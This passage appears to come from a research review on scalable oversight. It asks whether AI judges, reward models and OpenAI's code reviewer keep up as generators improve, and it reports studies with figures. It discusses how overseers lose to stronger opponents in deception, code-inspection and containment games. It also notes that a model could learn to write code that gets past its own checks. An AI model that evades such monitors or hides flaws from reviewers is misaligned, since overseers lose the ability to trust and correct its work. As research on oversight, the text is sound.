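A different prompt can change both rates. Rahmani and colleagues had models describe the problem's variables, constraints and type, then use that description to solve it again. Across five tasks, average accuracy rose from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. But the first prompt hadn't asked for this description, so some of the gain may come from better instructions, as Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier work.

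## Whether judging keeps pace with generating

Some methods for aligning AI systems, or getting them to do what people intend, depend on models judging other models' work. AI feedback supplies training labels, and critic models help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. The post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* defends a more ambitious plan OpenAI once had, in which models would do much of the alignment research and people would concentrate on evaluating it with other models' help.

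Model judgment improves as models become more capable, so methods that rely on it should improve too, but only if judgment improves at least as fast as errors become harder to catch. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes may be subtler.

### Better on the test, worse in use

Suppose every error is either plain or subtle. An old evaluator catches 80% of plain errors and 10% of subtle ones, while a new evaluator catches 95% and 30%. Plain errors make up 80% of an old generator's errors but only 20% of a new generator's.

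| Errors caught, out of 100 | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator's errors | 66 | 82 |
| New generator's errors | 24 | 43 |

The old evaluator catches 66% of the old generator's errors, and the new evaluator catches 82% of them. But a developer who upgrades both models catches 43% of the new generator's errors, down from 66% with the old pair.

That doesn't necessarily mean more errors get through. If the old generator makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers, the old evaluator misses 68 of them. If the new generator makes 100, the new evaluator misses 57. The number of missed errors rises only if the new generator makes 120 errors or more. That number matters less than the damage the missed errors do, which may grow as developers trust models with more important work.

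Newer critics find many more bugs than older ones on CRBugBench, but because the test is fixed, it can't show whether critics are keeping up with the bugs that newer models write.

### How hard stronger models' errors are to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on whether judging keeps pace with generating. It tested 15 models, each as both generator and judge, on questions with known answers. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict and were not shown the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

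The comparison covers only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so harder questions don't explain the difference. Weak models' wrong answers more often contradicted themselves, contained basic arithmetic mistakes or never reached a final answer. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason coherently from it. The two Qwen models may also share blind spots, but nearly every judge caught fewer errors as the generators got stronger.

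Judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving skill on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems, where guessing would score 50%. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and didn't reason at length, so current judges may do better on the same problems.

Software tests can also fall behind the models they check, since a fixed set of tests can't improve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used a larger set of tests to identify wrong programs written for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and measured how many of them passed the benchmark's original tests. Of the wrong programs, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's and 31% of GPT-4o's passed.

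Part of the problem is easier to fix for reward models, which give scores instead of a pass or fail. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers than of Llama 3.1 8B's. Iyengar then reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. With the reset marks, only nine of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about as many as chance would produce. This correction requires correctness labels for the new generator's answers.

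### When the judge and the generator improve together

Developers usually upgrade judges as well as generators. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the case in which one model does both jobs. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged its own answers, and the researchers kept those it rated highly. They used two measures of the benefit:

gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

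relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all the answers)

Suppose this filtering raises a small model's accuracy from 60% to 70% and a large model's from 90% to 93%. The gap is 10 points for the small model and 3 for the large one, but the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the model's original error rate, rises from 25% to 30%.

In mathematics, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute across the Qwen, Llama and Yi families of the time, while the plain gap showed no such trend. This favours the hopeful argument, since the larger models removed a greater share of their own errors even though those errors were presumably harder to see. But the trend appeared only with some ways of judging, such as reasoning before giving a score, and the smallest models gained almost nothing from any of them.

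Song and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. A stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, so whether upgrading both widens the gap depends on which effect is larger. When they trained models on the models' own filtered answers, the gap fell close to zero after two or three rounds for every model size tested.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which is in everyday use, has the same underlying model as Codex, the company's coding agent, whose code it often reviews. Trębacz and colleagues therefore expect the abilities to write and review code to improve together, but they don't assume that the reviewer will keep its advantage.

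A model can catch its own mistakes because checking an answer is a different task from producing one. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can focus on one claim, look up evidence for it and compare several attempts at the same problem. OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole project and run code, which helped it catch more serious bugs while raising fewer false alarms.

The reviewer still gives up some recall for precision, because each comment has to be worth the effort of checking it. Trębacz and colleagues' rule for valuing a reported bug, described earlier, implies a minimum precision:

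minimum precision = (V + F) / (S + F)

Here S is the saving from finding a real bug, V is the effort of checking, and F is the harm of a false alarm. In the earlier example, the minimum is 21%. If checking takes 30 minutes instead of five, the minimum rises to 57%.

Subtler bugs could therefore make a reviewer less useful even if its precision stays the same. In a talk on work with colleagues, Trębacz described several of the reviewer's comments that had seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right.

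Finding a bug can take far fewer tokens than writing the code. Researchers tested the current reviewer with different amounts of reasoning on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. But with less reasoning, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

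This experiment can't reveal bugs that OpenAI's reviewers consistently miss, because it includes only problems that earlier reviewers had caught. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited to known problems and that judging new ones would require more human work.

In everyday use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. People change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The difference may arise because comments on Codex's code are wrong more often, but people may also care less about code they didn't write, or they may use Codex for different tasks. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code and see no sign that oversight is getting much weaker.

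That conclusion is reasonable for the comments the reviewer makes, but the two percentages don't count the bugs it misses, and they compare two kinds of code, not successive versions of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean, direct measure of the reviewer's advantage, and that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own checks. They also report fewer cases of accepted code later needing fixes, which is more relevant to missed bugs, but they give no figures.

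### Oversight as a contest

An error is harder to catch if the generator is trying to hide it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. Depending on the game, the overseer has to spot a deceptive player, judge a debate, inspect code or contain a fictional AI system. Models of different strengths played both roles and received a chess-style rating for each:

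P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general capability. The slopes of the lines show how quickly overseers and their opponents improve as general capability rises. Suppose each extra point of general capability adds 0.5 points to an overseer's rating in the game and 0.8 to an opponent's. If two evenly matched players both gain 200 points of general capability, the overseer falls 60 points behind and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 41%.

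Overseers improved faster with model capability than their opponents did in three of the four games. Opponents improved faster in the code game, but the stronger ones were only more likely to produce code that met the game's rules. Code that met the rules was no more likely to fool the overseer when it came from a stronger opponent.

Steeper slopes don't help much if the opponent is far more capable. Engels and colleagues estimated the overseer's chances of winning against an opponent 400 points ahead in general capability, a gap at which Chatbot Arena users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The chances were 9.4%, 10.0% and 13.5% in three of the games, and 51.7% in the debate game, where a judge would win half the time by guessing.

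Those figures allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to act as adversaries, and escaping in a game is very different from escaping in reality.

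### The case for optimism

Checking work is often much easier than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives examples from puzzles, sport, consumer products and academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. If they accept a quarter of submissions, chance agreement is 62.5%, so 77% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.39. The reviews are therefore informative but quite noisy.

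An evaluator may also not need to be as strong as the generator. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs that experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, and scores ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average. Combining 12 verdicts from prompts designed to find different kinds of error raised their scores by up to 9.1 points and brought Qwen3.5-35B level with the leading models.

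*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps in their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. All three judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, but a model can do this with little skill at judging. If 80% of its steps are right, approving every step scores 80%, and approving all but a quarter of the wrong ones scores 85%.

Developers can also try to keep the judge ahead of the generator. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a proof-writing model against a judge, then retrained the judge on new proofs that were hard to check. To label those proofs, they ran the judge many times and used further checks to confirm that the flaws it reported were real. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labeling. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

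The approach takes more and more computation. It also labels a proof "correct" whenever no run of the judge finds a real flaw, so if every run misses a flaw, the judge trains on a wrong label. In spot checks, the labels matched expert judgments well, but that may be harder to confirm once the proofs are too difficult for most experts.

### Where checking isn't easier

A model may be unable to check an answer even when checking is easy in theory. Song and colleagues tested models on small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only means looking for repeated numbers. Filtering its own answers raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the three smaller Qwen2 models did not improve when they filtered theirs.

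Factual questions showed almost no gap at any model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a more complicated pattern. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, so checking was easier at first, but this advantage usually disappeared with more training. When the researchers then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A judge like this could approve outdated answers that it would no longer give.

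In some tasks, checking an output is harder than producing it. The post on OpenAI's plan gives two examples. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code may also be harder than rewriting the code from scratch, especially if running the code would be dangerous.

Alignment research may include tasks of this kind. Most of the post's examples have a scoreboard, a product to try or an answer to test, but a proposal for making future AI systems safe may have nothing similar. On TASTE, where judges compare such proposals, most leading models score close to chance. If models could write persuasive proposals but not tell which would work, more capable models might produce more research without making it easier to know which of it to trust.
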